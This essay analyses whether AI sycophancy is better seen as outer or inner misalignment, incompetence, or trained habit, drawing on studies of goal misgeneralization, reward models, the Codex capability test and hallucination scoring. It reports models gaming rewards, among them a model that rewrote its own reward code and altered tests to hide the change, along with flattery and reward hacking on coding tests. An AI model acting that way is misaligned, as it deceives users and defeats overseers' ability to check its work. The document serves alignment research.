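One of their experiments used an agent in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for reaching the correct next sphere, lost reward for reaching a wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present and dropped out at random. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route, even though it received no reward for following.

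The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, steered competently around the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Ideally, it would have noticed the penalties, left the partner and explored. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Shah and colleagues count the upside-down case as a failure of capability and the anti-expert case as goal misgeneralization.

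Sycophancy can arise in much the same way if the user takes the place of the partner who is always right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment, following earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues, in which a model trained on greatest common divisor problems. In every training example, the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model then also confirmed wrong answers. The test set includes problems with no proposed answer, which help show whether the model can still do the arithmetic.

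*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, on a similar dataset in which the users were right. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that the user was correct, the model usually confirmed fewer wrong answers afterward, including on other kinds of task. The statement apparently gave the model a reason to agree that did not apply to users in general. This is good evidence that sound examples can teach sycophancy, though it comes from small models trained on a deliberately narrow set of examples.

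### What counts as the specification?

Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the objective they use to train the system, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. A failure is outer misalignment if the training objective differs from what the designers want, and inner misalignment if the behaviour differs from the training objective. In the game with the spheres, the training objective is a short piece of code. For an assistant trained on human preferences, several things could count as the training objective.

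Suppose a developer wants candid comments on users' arguments. The developer tells raters to prefer the more accurate reply and give no credit for praise. But the raters are in a hurry, and some find the praise convincing. When an argument is weak and its author likes it, they choose the flattering reply 62% of the time. The reward model learns this preference, and the assistant learns to flatter.

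If "the specification" means the fitted reward model or the ratings, this failure is outer misspecification, because both differ from what the developer wanted and the assistant does what scores well. If it means the instructions, the failure is inner, because the instructions were right and the assistant departed from them. If it means what the developer wanted, every failure is inner, because the specification then always matches what the developer wanted.

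Even on the inner reading, this case isn't goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues reserve that term for models that received correct feedback in training. Much of the feedback here was incorrect by the standard of the instructions. A case with sound instructions and faulty feedback doesn't fit well under either "bad specification" or "wrong lesson".

The verdict changes again if the fault lies elsewhere in the process:

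| What went wrong | If the specification is the instructions | If it is the ratings | If it is the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions ask for praise, and everyone follows them | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| The instructions are sound, but raters reward agreement | Inner | Outer | Outer |
| The ratings are sound, but the reward model learns the wrong pattern from them | Inner | Inner | Outer |
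| The reward model is sound too, but the assistant learns to agree with everyone | Inner | Inner | Inner |

*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes how a reward model can go wrong even when the underlying signal is perfect. The signal may be too expensive to use throughout training, so developers fit a reward model to a sample of it, and the model is wrong about situations outside that sample. For example, experts might flawlessly rate a few thousand comments on arguments, but if the accurate comments in that sample also happened to be the warm ones, the reward model could learn to score comments by their warmth.

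OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had contained mostly innocent questions, so that "provide an informative answer" fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model had learned what the raters rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with each other about such answers, and Shah and colleagues did not choose between the two explanations.

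Disagreement among raters would not make the ratings harmless, since optimization can amplify even a slight lean.

### Correcting the ratings

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts from the idea that competent misbehaviour is an outer failure if it would earn high reward and an inner failure if it would earn low reward. This test may not settle how to classify the flattering reply, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to situations unlike those in training. And if we care about what caused the misbehaviour, only the rewards that the model actually received could have shaped it.

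Ngo therefore suggests asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect. It is clearly inner if the misbehaviour would persist despite extensive changes to the rewards because of the model's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead it to learn one pattern when several fit the data. Many cases will fall in between, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything a model does.

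To apply this to flattery, a developer would keep the starting model, prompts, candidate replies and training settings the same. Experts would check each argument and replace the faulty ratings. The developer would then fit a new reward model, retrain the assistant and measure flattery on fresh prompts.

The result depends partly on how strongly the new ratings favour candour. In the earlier worked example, the starting model flattered in 30% of replies. Neutral ratings would leave that rate unchanged, while ratings that preferred the candid reply 62% of the time would lower it to about 6%. So if flattery stays at 30%, it may only be because the new ratings did nothing to reduce a habit the model already had.

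A successful correction can also mislead. If developers added examples in which the user is wrong to the divisor problems and the model stopped confirming wrong answers, that would not show that any original label was wrong. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a simple game where agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not, even though the reward was the same. To help separate the two causes, developers could retrain one copy of the assistant with corrected ratings on the old prompts and another with the original raters on a wider range of prompts. If only the first copy improved, that would point to the ratings, and if only the second improved, that would point to gaps in the prompts.

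The choice of measure matters as well. Yao and colleagues note that the rate at which a model changes its answer depends both on how much a user's claim influences it and on how firmly it held the answer. They measure firmness as a gap:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the user's answer)

The "push" is the amount by which the user's claim reduces this gap, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's 10%. The gap is about 2.1, so a push of 1.5 is not enough. With probabilities of 60% and 20%, the gap is only 1.1, so the same push is enough. Retraining could therefore make an assistant give in less often just by making it more confident in its own answers, without reducing the push from the user's opinion.

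### What comparable experiments found

No published study appears to have run this test in full on flattery, but a few come close. The closest may be by Blank and colleagues, who swapped which replies were labelled "preferred", after which OLMo 3 almost never abandoned a correct answer. They used 11 challenges and 1,000 questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, and the labels clearly mattered a great deal.

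However, the original labels sensibly favoured the model with better answers, so reversing them was not a correction. By Ngo's standard, this is far from a clear outer failure, because the researchers found no small set of bad ratings to fix. It isn't a clear inner failure either, since different labels prevented the behaviour.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the judge's rubric, which is closer to changing the instructions. This had a small effect, so evidently much of the agreement did not depend on the rubric. However, none of those rubrics was designed to require accuracy.

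A blunter approach is to leave the ratings out, as Yang and colleagues effectively did by testing models before preference training. Most of the sycophancy was already there. SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers less often after preference training, with its score falling from 53.4% to 48.0%. The team also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the imitation stage. The researchers warn that these scores are suggestive and do not establish what caused the behaviour.

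Some deference begins in pretraining. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Later training changed how strong this tendency was but not how the models ranked the sources. Correcting the ratings used to train such a model would probably leave much of the deference in place unless the new ratings penalized it.

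### When a bad target teaches a further lesson

A faulty reward can also be followed by a faulty generalization. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could game. Early tasks rewarded it for echoing the user's political views, and later ones for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then tested the model, without training it, on a final task where it could edit the code that computed its own reward.

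The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A version trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. The training target was wrong in the case of political flattery, because the model was rewarded for it. Nobody had rewarded the model for editing its own reward, so that behaviour came from how it generalized what it had learned.

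The team also retrained the model not to game the early tasks. It then tampered with its reward less often, but did not stop entirely. This was a kind of corrected-reward test, though the correction came after the model had learned to game its tasks. The tasks were artificial and the tampering was rare. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which still uses the outer/inner distinction, real production training environments have since led to egregious misalignment when models hacked their rewards.

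Other later work suggests that the target need not look wrong. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was incorrect, with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by tailoring its code to the tests. They kept only honest solutions, removed the encouragement from the prompt and trained models on the remaining 146 examples.

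GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. But every model tested cheated more after this training than after training that left the encouragement in the prompt. The reasoning that came with the solutions probably explains this. About half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% recognized that a test was wrong. Turner argues that training reinforced the habit of considering the cheat along with the honest result. A commenter proposed checking this by training on the answers without the reasoning, and the team agreed that the experiment would be valuable.

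The labels were perfect as judgments of the final code. But if they should also have reflected why the model chose that code, some of them rewarded the wrong thing. Ngo anticipated such shifts, expecting more failures to count as outer as developers learn to reward what happens inside a model. He sees this as an advantage because developers can more easily fix a failure they can trace to a reward.

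### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Alex Turner had already objected to the distinction in 2022, in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*. He compares a reward to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like one. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat rewards something other than what the trainer ultimately wants, but the dog still learns to stand. On this view, explaining an assistant's flattery requires describing how the ratings changed the model.

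Turner also quotes Paul Christiano as saying that one generally can't look at a system and identify an outer part and an inner part. Christiano uses the terms mostly for a two-step plan: find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has internalized it. Hubinger has also acknowledged that using the terms presumes this plan is the right way to build an aligned model. Terms designed for dividing up a plan may not be suitable for diagnosing a failure.

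In Turner's essay, an imagined defender argues that developers control rewards much better than they control what a model learns from them. Turner accepts this. He also accepts that rewarding good behaviour is better than rewarding bad, other things being equal, and that for a game like chess it is fine to reward wins and treat winning as the objective. He reports that Rohin Shah compares the idea that training produces reward-maximizers to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. One reader of the essay concluded that if rewards shape a model only indirectly, developers have even less control over the result than they thought.

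Turner's strongest arguments are against the hope of writing a reward that no clever system could exploit. They apply much less to narrower questions, such as whether raters preferred flattery. That question can be answered, and the answer affects whether a developer should spend money on better raters or on more varied prompts.

Where to draw the line is still a problem. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* maintains that if optimization succeeds, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer failure. That would include the agent that followed the anti-expert, which Shah and colleagues treat as a model case of inner failure. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes deciding beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the training process. A developer could decide that raters must cover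 cases where an author is fond of a weak argument, or that the assistant should work out for itself how to handle them. Either choice gives a clear verdict, but the verdict then partly reflects the choice. Google DeepMind has also remarked that faulty inputs and flawed cognition may not be separable.

The distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of skill is no clearer. If an observer infers an assistant's goal from everything it does and makes no allowance for mistakes, the inferred goal will be to do exactly what it does. The assistant can never fall short of that goal, so every failure will look like a failure of goals. To allow for mistakes, the observer has to decide which lapses are mistakes and which are odd preferences.

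## Can flattery be mere incompetence?

If the assistant praised the weak argument out of incompetence, it might have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it might have lacked a skill, such as judging when someone else's opinion is a good reason to change its own.

### An honest mistake about the user

People who share their work often want encouragement. An assistant that reads "I really like this argument" as a request for encouragement could be trying to help but be wrong about what this user wants. On Christiano's *de dicto* reading, that assistant is aligned despite its mistake.

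The best evidence for this account comes from Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They showed language models messages from people seeking advice and asked for the three most likely descriptions of what each person was thinking and looking for. Some messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers used only posts by people who had. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of advice seekers, and it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers for the Reddit posts. For a sample of ordinary chatbot use, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

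The team also found a possible reason for this mistake. In a survey, people expected objective information more often when they imagined asking an AI a question than when they imagined asking another person the same question. Models learn from conversations between people, in which a comforting reply is often the right one. An assistant could therefore be offering comfort, as a friend would, to a user who wants an assessment.

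These assumptions seem to affect behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted the associated internal activity, the models' sycophancy changed, mostly in the expected directions. The exception was the assumption that the user wants objectivity, which had the opposite of the predicted effect.

The study supports the claim that models often assume users want reassurance, and the survey suggests that this assumption is often wrong. But flattery is an honest mistake only if the model was also trying to give users what they wanted, and the study doesn't show that. An assistant trying to win approval would also benefit from noticing which users seek validation. The researchers also say they use "assumptions" only as shorthand.

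Models can also correctly describe what a user wants. One Reddit poster asked if they were wrong to tell a coworker that being fat is unhealthy. Llama 3.3 70B rated the poster's desire for objectivity at 0.8 out of 1 and their desire for validation at 0.6. If the model still reassured the poster, a mistake about what the poster wanted would not explain it well.

### A missing skill

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Ozy Brennan writes that developers want an assistant to be pleasant and to accept correction when it is wrong, but they don't know how to teach this skill without also getting an assistant that agrees with users who are wrong.

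An assistant could look sycophantic without trying to please anyone if it can't tell correct objections from mistaken ones. Suppose 70% of its answers are right, and users object to 90% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. In 100 answers, they object to 27 wrong ones and 14 right ones. If users who object to a wrong answer also supply the right one, the assistant's best policy is to give in every time, which corrects 27 answers but abandons 14 that were right.

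Suppose a new version gets 95% of its answers right while users object at the same rates. Out of every 100 answers, they object to 4.5 wrong ones and 19 right ones. Giving in made sense for the weaker model, but it is a serious fault in the stronger one because it is now a mistake about four times in five.

Incompetence explains yielding to objections better than it explains praising a weak argument, where nobody has corrected the assistant and the skill it needs is finding flaws. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the assistant's comments changed with the user's stated opinion, though the text stayed the same. An assistant that criticizes an argument when the user gives no opinion of it has at least some ability to see what is wrong with it. If it praises the same argument when the user likes it, either the user's enthusiasm interfered with that ability or the assistant didn't use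 it.

### The capability test

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed a way to tell inability from misalignment. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Its researchers wanted to measure intent alignment, but it was unclear to what extent such a model could be described as having intent. They therefore wrote a test that refers only to abilities. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both:

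- outputting A instead, and
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" if a better prompt, a little further training or a direct change to its internals would bring out the ability without adding a new one, even if the model doesn't normally show it. A model also counts as capable if it can do some other task that requires the ability. The paper presents these conditions as sufficient for misalignment but not as necessary, so a model that fails to meet them could still be misaligned.

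#### The experiment with buggy code

The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one version the solutions were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one. A further version added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. Since Codex wrote better programs after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could have done so after buggy ones too. For the other condition, they assumed that a little training would teach the model to detect the instruction. On this basis they judged Codex misaligned.

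The buggy examples might instead have made Codex unable to write good code. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the public code Codex was trained on contains many similar mistakes. A later study, *Large language models of code fail at completing code with potential bugs*, found that a single potential bug cut one model's pass rate by more than half, and that several remedies still left a significant gap in performance. Part of the drop may reflect a harder task, because the model had to work around a bug in the program it was completing.

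Codex, now a historical case, was not a chat assistant and had not gone through preference training. But the experiment on Codex has the same structure as the flattery experiments. In both, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the quality of the answer and check whether the quality falls.

#### Applying the test to flattery

For the weak argument, A is a candid assessment and B is praise. To check whether the assistant can output A, an investigator could submit the argument without the line about liking it, or ask for the most serious objection to it. If the assistant identifies the flaw, it can output A. The investigator could then show it many messages from users who had separately said whether they wanted an assessment or encouragement, and ask it to sort the messages by what the user wanted. If it sorts them reliably and still praises weak arguments for users who want an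 assessment, it is misaligned under the test.

Under the capability test, an assistant that fails to give the user what they wanted is misaligned if it could have worked out what that was and provided it, whatever it was trying to do. Suppose Christiano's shopper had a note in his pocket saying that H prefers oranges, but forgot about it and bought apples. He was still trying to get what H wanted, so he is aligned on Christiano's definition, but he is misaligned under the capability test because he could have found out that H wanted oranges and bought them. The same two classifications apply to the honest flatterer if it could have read the user correctly.

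Beth Barnes, who worked on the Codex definition, later called for research on measuring alignment in existing models. She proposed counting a model as "obviously misaligned" if, for example, it gives a wrong answer despite demonstrating knowledge of the right one in another context, or performs much better after a prompt change that would not help a human. An assistant whose criticism improves when the user leaves out "I really like this argument" is a good candidate for that label.

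Barnes also thought the largest models of 2021 could say "I don't know" and tell common misconceptions from correct answers to fairly well-known questions, but couldn't distinguish real wisdom from things that merely sound wise. A model of that period that praised a hollow but impressive argument might therefore have been incompetent. If a newer model can tell that the argument is hollow, the same praise counts as misalignment. As models improve, the test will classify more flattery as misalignment, even if their aims haven't changed.

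### Objections to the test

A commenter on Barnes's post pointed out that users who prefer working code to buggy code do so all else being equal. They may also want code that is short, clear and elegant. Showing that a model could have written working code therefore doesn't show that it could have written code the user would have preferred overall. To call the model misaligned, an investigator would also need to know that it understood how the user weighs these qualities against each other.

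Someone who shares an argument might want to know its flaws, to be treated kindly and to feel like continuing to work on it. A blunt list of errors would satisfy only the first wish, so an assistant needs more than the ability to list errors if it is to satisfy all three without flattery.

Another commenter agreed that the definition contains an implicit "all else being equal", but didn't expect it to change many conclusions about the models of the time. The commenter said that A would ideally be the best answer according to the user and B would be every worse answer, though narrower categories are easier to analyse. The commenter also favoured applying the test to categories of output, because with single examples an investigator could pick out cases where a model that was guessing at random happened to know what the user wanted.

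A better experiment on flattery would ask the assistant for a reply that was both candid and kind, tell users whether the argument held up, and then let them choose between that reply and the original praise. If they usually chose the candid reply, their other wishes would not excuse the praise. If they still preferred the praise, the assistant may have served them well.

Another objection is that Codex was doing what its developers had trained it to do. It learned to continue text in the most probable way, and buggy code is a probable continuation of buggy code. On this view, it is a mistake to treat Codex as a helper that works out what people mean. Someone who wants good code from a text simulator should write a prompt that good code would be likely to come after.

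The usual reply is that users care whether the program solves their problem, whatever its training objective was. If following that objective were a defence, it would also excuse every system that exploits a badly written reward. A researcher who had raised the simulator objection soon accepted "misalignment" as the right word. The reply doesn't require Codex to have a hostile aim, or any aim. The paper put "trying" in quotation marks when it said Codex was better characterized as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user.

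The simulator defence is weaker for a modern assistant, because its developers trained it to do more than continue text. But the assistant may still have some tendency to reply the way the text it learned from would continue, and in that text, a person who says they love their own essay may usually get a compliment.

### Confident guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ignorance, which people often blame when a model confidently states a falsehood, is only part of the explanation. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

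Some of these errors are hard to avoid. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that doesn't know a date could still say so, but the way developers score models discourages this.

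Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

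They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering beats "I don't know" only above the stated threshold.

| Chance that the guess is right | No deduction (t = 0) | 1 point deducted (t = 0.5) | 9 points deducted (t = 0.9) |
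|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Not knowing someone's birthday is incompetence, but it doesn't explain why a model presents a guess as a fact. The same distinction applies to flattery. An assistant may be unable to find the flaw in an argument from an unfamiliar field. That explains why it doesn't mention the flaw, but not why it calls the argument compelling instead of saying it couldn't check the central step.

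#### Is it misalignment if the model could have done otherwise?

Brennan classes both guessing and flattery as misalignment. A model can easily say "I don't know" or disagree with the user, and it can often tell when it is uncertain. Brennan blames training that rewarded shameless guesses and flattering replies. Brennan compares two military drones that each shoot a child. One can't aim, while the other has learned to shoot anyone wearing a hat, because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't. People who mistake the second drone's problem for bad aim will underestimate what it can do.

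Producing a disagreeing sentence takes very little skill, though, since a program that printed "your argument is weak" at random could do it. Knowing when the sentence is true and when the user wants to hear it is harder. In Brennan's own account of correction, nobody knows how to teach an assistant to yield only when it should. That problem could be a missing skill as easily as a wrong goal. The essay also allows that a coding assistant might sincerely try to do what the user wants but fail to understand an instruction any person would understand.

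A reader of the essay asked why this usage wouldn't make every departure from ideal behaviour a case of misalignment, including an ordinary bug in old-fashioned software. The reader thought alignment was worth studying because it described a new kind of failure, in which a machine would act as if it were actively hostile.

The capability test partly answers this question. Suppose a sorting program puts names in the wrong order because a comparison is reversed. A tiny edit would fix it, but the program isn't misaligned under the test because it can't tell which order a user wants. That exemption doesn't cover an assistant that can tell what its user wants. But the reader is right that "misaligned" then covers many failures that involve no hostility, and someone who hears the word applied to an assistant because it flatters may infer much more than the test established.

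The philosopher Leonard Dung also argues that current language models are misaligned, since inability doesn't explain their failures. He considers a system aligned if it has the goals its designers want it to have. By his deliberately minimal definition, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program that plays badly can still have the goal of winning, so poor results alone don't make it misaligned.

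Dung's main cases are the false and offensive statements of early ChatGPT, and a game-playing agent that OpenAI trained on a boat race. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a spot where it could circle indefinitely, hitting targets and crashing into things, and scored more than it could have by racing properly. Dung gives several reasons for thinking that such systems could have done what their designers wanted:

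- The wanted behaviour looks no harder than what the system already does. Racing normally is easier than discovering the exploit.
- Less capable systems sometimes behave better. A weaker agent might never find the exploit and would simply race.
- For language models, a small change of prompt can greatly improve the answer, so the knowledge must already have been there.

The difficulty of flattery is poor evidence against incompetence, because praising an argument is usually easier than finding its flaw, and an assistant could write a paragraph of praise without following the argument at all. The assistant's response to different prompts is much better evidence. If it finds the flaw when the user asks for criticism, it had the skill to find it. It might still have misjudged whether this user wanted criticism, and testing that possibility requires separate evidence.

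Dung considers the defence that ChatGPT pursues its designers' goal because they trained it to earn good ratings. He answers that ratings were only a means to honest, helpful and harmless answers. He also treats misalignment as a matter of degree, so a system that sought bad ratings would be more misaligned than one that sought good ones. On this account, a flattering assistant can count as misaligned because "please the user" predicts its replies well. Since the goal is only a useful description, an assistant that praises merely out of habit could also count as misaligned.

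### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Incompetence often looks erratic, while flattery errs in a predictable direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard piece of statistics to measure this difference. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

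Suppose a fair reader would give a weak argument 4 out of 10, and two assistants each rate it four times for a user who likes it.

| | Ratings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering assistant | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 3% |
| Erratic assistant | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |

Nearly all of the flattering assistant's error is bias, so averaging repeated ratings would bring the result closer to 8, which doesn't help the user. Averaging the erratic assistant's ratings would bring the result closer to 5, which is only one point too high.

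A tendency to agree with the user counts as bias only if the user's opinion is the same in every trial. Suppose an assistant rates every argument 3 points too high for users who like it and 3 points too low for users who dislike it. For each kind of user, the whole error is bias. If an experiment mixed the two kinds equally and treated the user's opinion as random variation, the average rating would be right and the whole error would be counted as variance. Hägele and colleagues vary the example questions that precede some of their tasks, so anyone applying their method to flattery would have to decide which parts of the prompt to hold fixed.

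#### What the study found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied between samples. Even on a single question, answers that followed unusually long reasoning were less consistent than those that followed short reasoning, though about as accurate. The researchers say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

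Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected, and left bias unchanged. The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

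They didn't study flattery, and a short reply to someone who likes an argument is very different from the long tasks where variance dominated. Their results therefore give little reason to expect flattery to be erratic. Sharma and colleagues found that feedback shifted toward the user's stated opinion, a consistent lean that this method would count as bias.

#### Why bias does not establish a motive

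A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, but it isn't pursuing anything. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless associate bias with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon after their study, argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smallest models consistently fell short because they couldn't follow the procedure well, and nobody would say they preferred a different point. The critique adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no incoherence at all.

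One of the study's researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The narrower term is the right one for flattery. Consistent praise rules out random slips as the main explanation, but it could still come from an aim of winning approval, a settled but false belief that users want encouragement, or a verbal habit.

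Hägele and colleagues also suggest dividing bias according to its source:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − what the developer intended)

Suppose the reward model in the example gives its highest score to a rating of 7. The flattering assistant's average rating of 8 is then 1 point above the rating that training rewarded most, which is itself 3 points above the fair rating of 4. The researchers believed that the training objective in their own tasks had no meaningful fault. Where the objective does have one, they worry that it will come to cause most of the error, because more capable models should get better at everything except correcting a wrong target.

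Developers could test whether flattery comes from incompetence by training a series of increasingly capable assistants on the same ratings. Flattery caused by a lack of skill should become rarer as the assistants improve, while flattery that the ratings reward should persist and might become more skilful.

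## Does carrying out a trained habit count as having a motive?

An assistant that praises weak arguments purely out of verbal habit may be able to find their flaws, yet not be aiming at anything. It seems wrong to call it incompetent or to say that it was trying to please. Biologists know this kind of case well, since animals do many things that help them reproduce without thinking about reproduction.

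### Executing a trait and pursuing what produced it

The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Selection responds to a trait's average effect over many generations, so it can't adjust what one animal does in one situation. In the wiki's example, if taste adjusted to maximize fitness, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, but they still enjoy cheeseburgers.

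Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He warned against confusing a designer's purpose with a property of the thing designed. Someone who thought a screwdriver itself contained the purpose of driving screws might be surprised when it didn't reshape itself to fit a different kind of screw.

Alex Turner made a parallel argument about machine learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, and Turner argued that the resulting agent usually won't care about reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner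 later added that the essay concerns one family of training algorithms, which includes PPO, a method developers have often used to train assistants. Even with these algorithms, a network could learn to predict what earns reward and plan accordingly, so his argument is better taken as a default expectation than as a law.

The question is hard partly because "reward" has two roles. In 2026 slides on rewards in natural agents, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the requirement that a reward provide a signal for updating from the requirement that it be something the agent tries to achieve. A rating can meet the first requirement for an assistant without meeting the second.

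An agent that merely executes its traits may still want something. *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that some behaviours evolved as mechanical responses, such as growing towards light, but more complicated animals evolved drives such as hunger and had to work out how to satisfy them. Someone who opens the fridge and eats a slice of cheese is executing an adaptation and also wants the cheese.

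The assistant that praised the weak argument could likewise have a habit of praise, a drive to win users' approval, or a drive to get a high score from the reward model. These traits would lead to different behavior in unusual situations. Suppose a string of nonsense characters made the reward model give any reply top marks, though users hated seeing it. An assistant that pursued the score and knew about the string would use it. One that wanted approval would leave it out, and so would one with a habit of praise. Now suppose a user likes their own argument but says they only respect people who harshly criticize their work. The assistant that wants approval has a reason to turn critical, while the one with the habit may keep praising.

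### What makes an output intentional?

Telling these cases apart requires an account of what it means to aim at something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of the agent's reasons. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

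In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it. The loss of the car is therefore a side effect, even though he foresees it.

The full definition allows for agents with several reasons and for circumstances that vary. Let π be what the agent does, π̂ an alternative it could have chosen, and U the total value to the agent of what happens. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y, in a set of circumstances W, if:

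E[U given π] ≤ E[U given π̂, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π]

The left side is the value the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the value it would expect from the alternative if someone guaranteed the outcomes in Y. No smaller Y or W may satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects and lucky results.

Suppose an assistant values only the user's approval, which is worth 1 point. Of ten equally common kinds of user, flattery pleases nine, and candour pleases four of those nine, so flattery has an expected value of 0.9 and candour 0.4. If approval from the five kinds of user whom only flattery pleases were guaranteed, candour would also be worth 0.9. This meets the condition, so the assistant intends to win approval from those five. It also gets approval from the other four, but it doesn't intend that approval in the sense defined, because they would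 have approved of a candid reply too.

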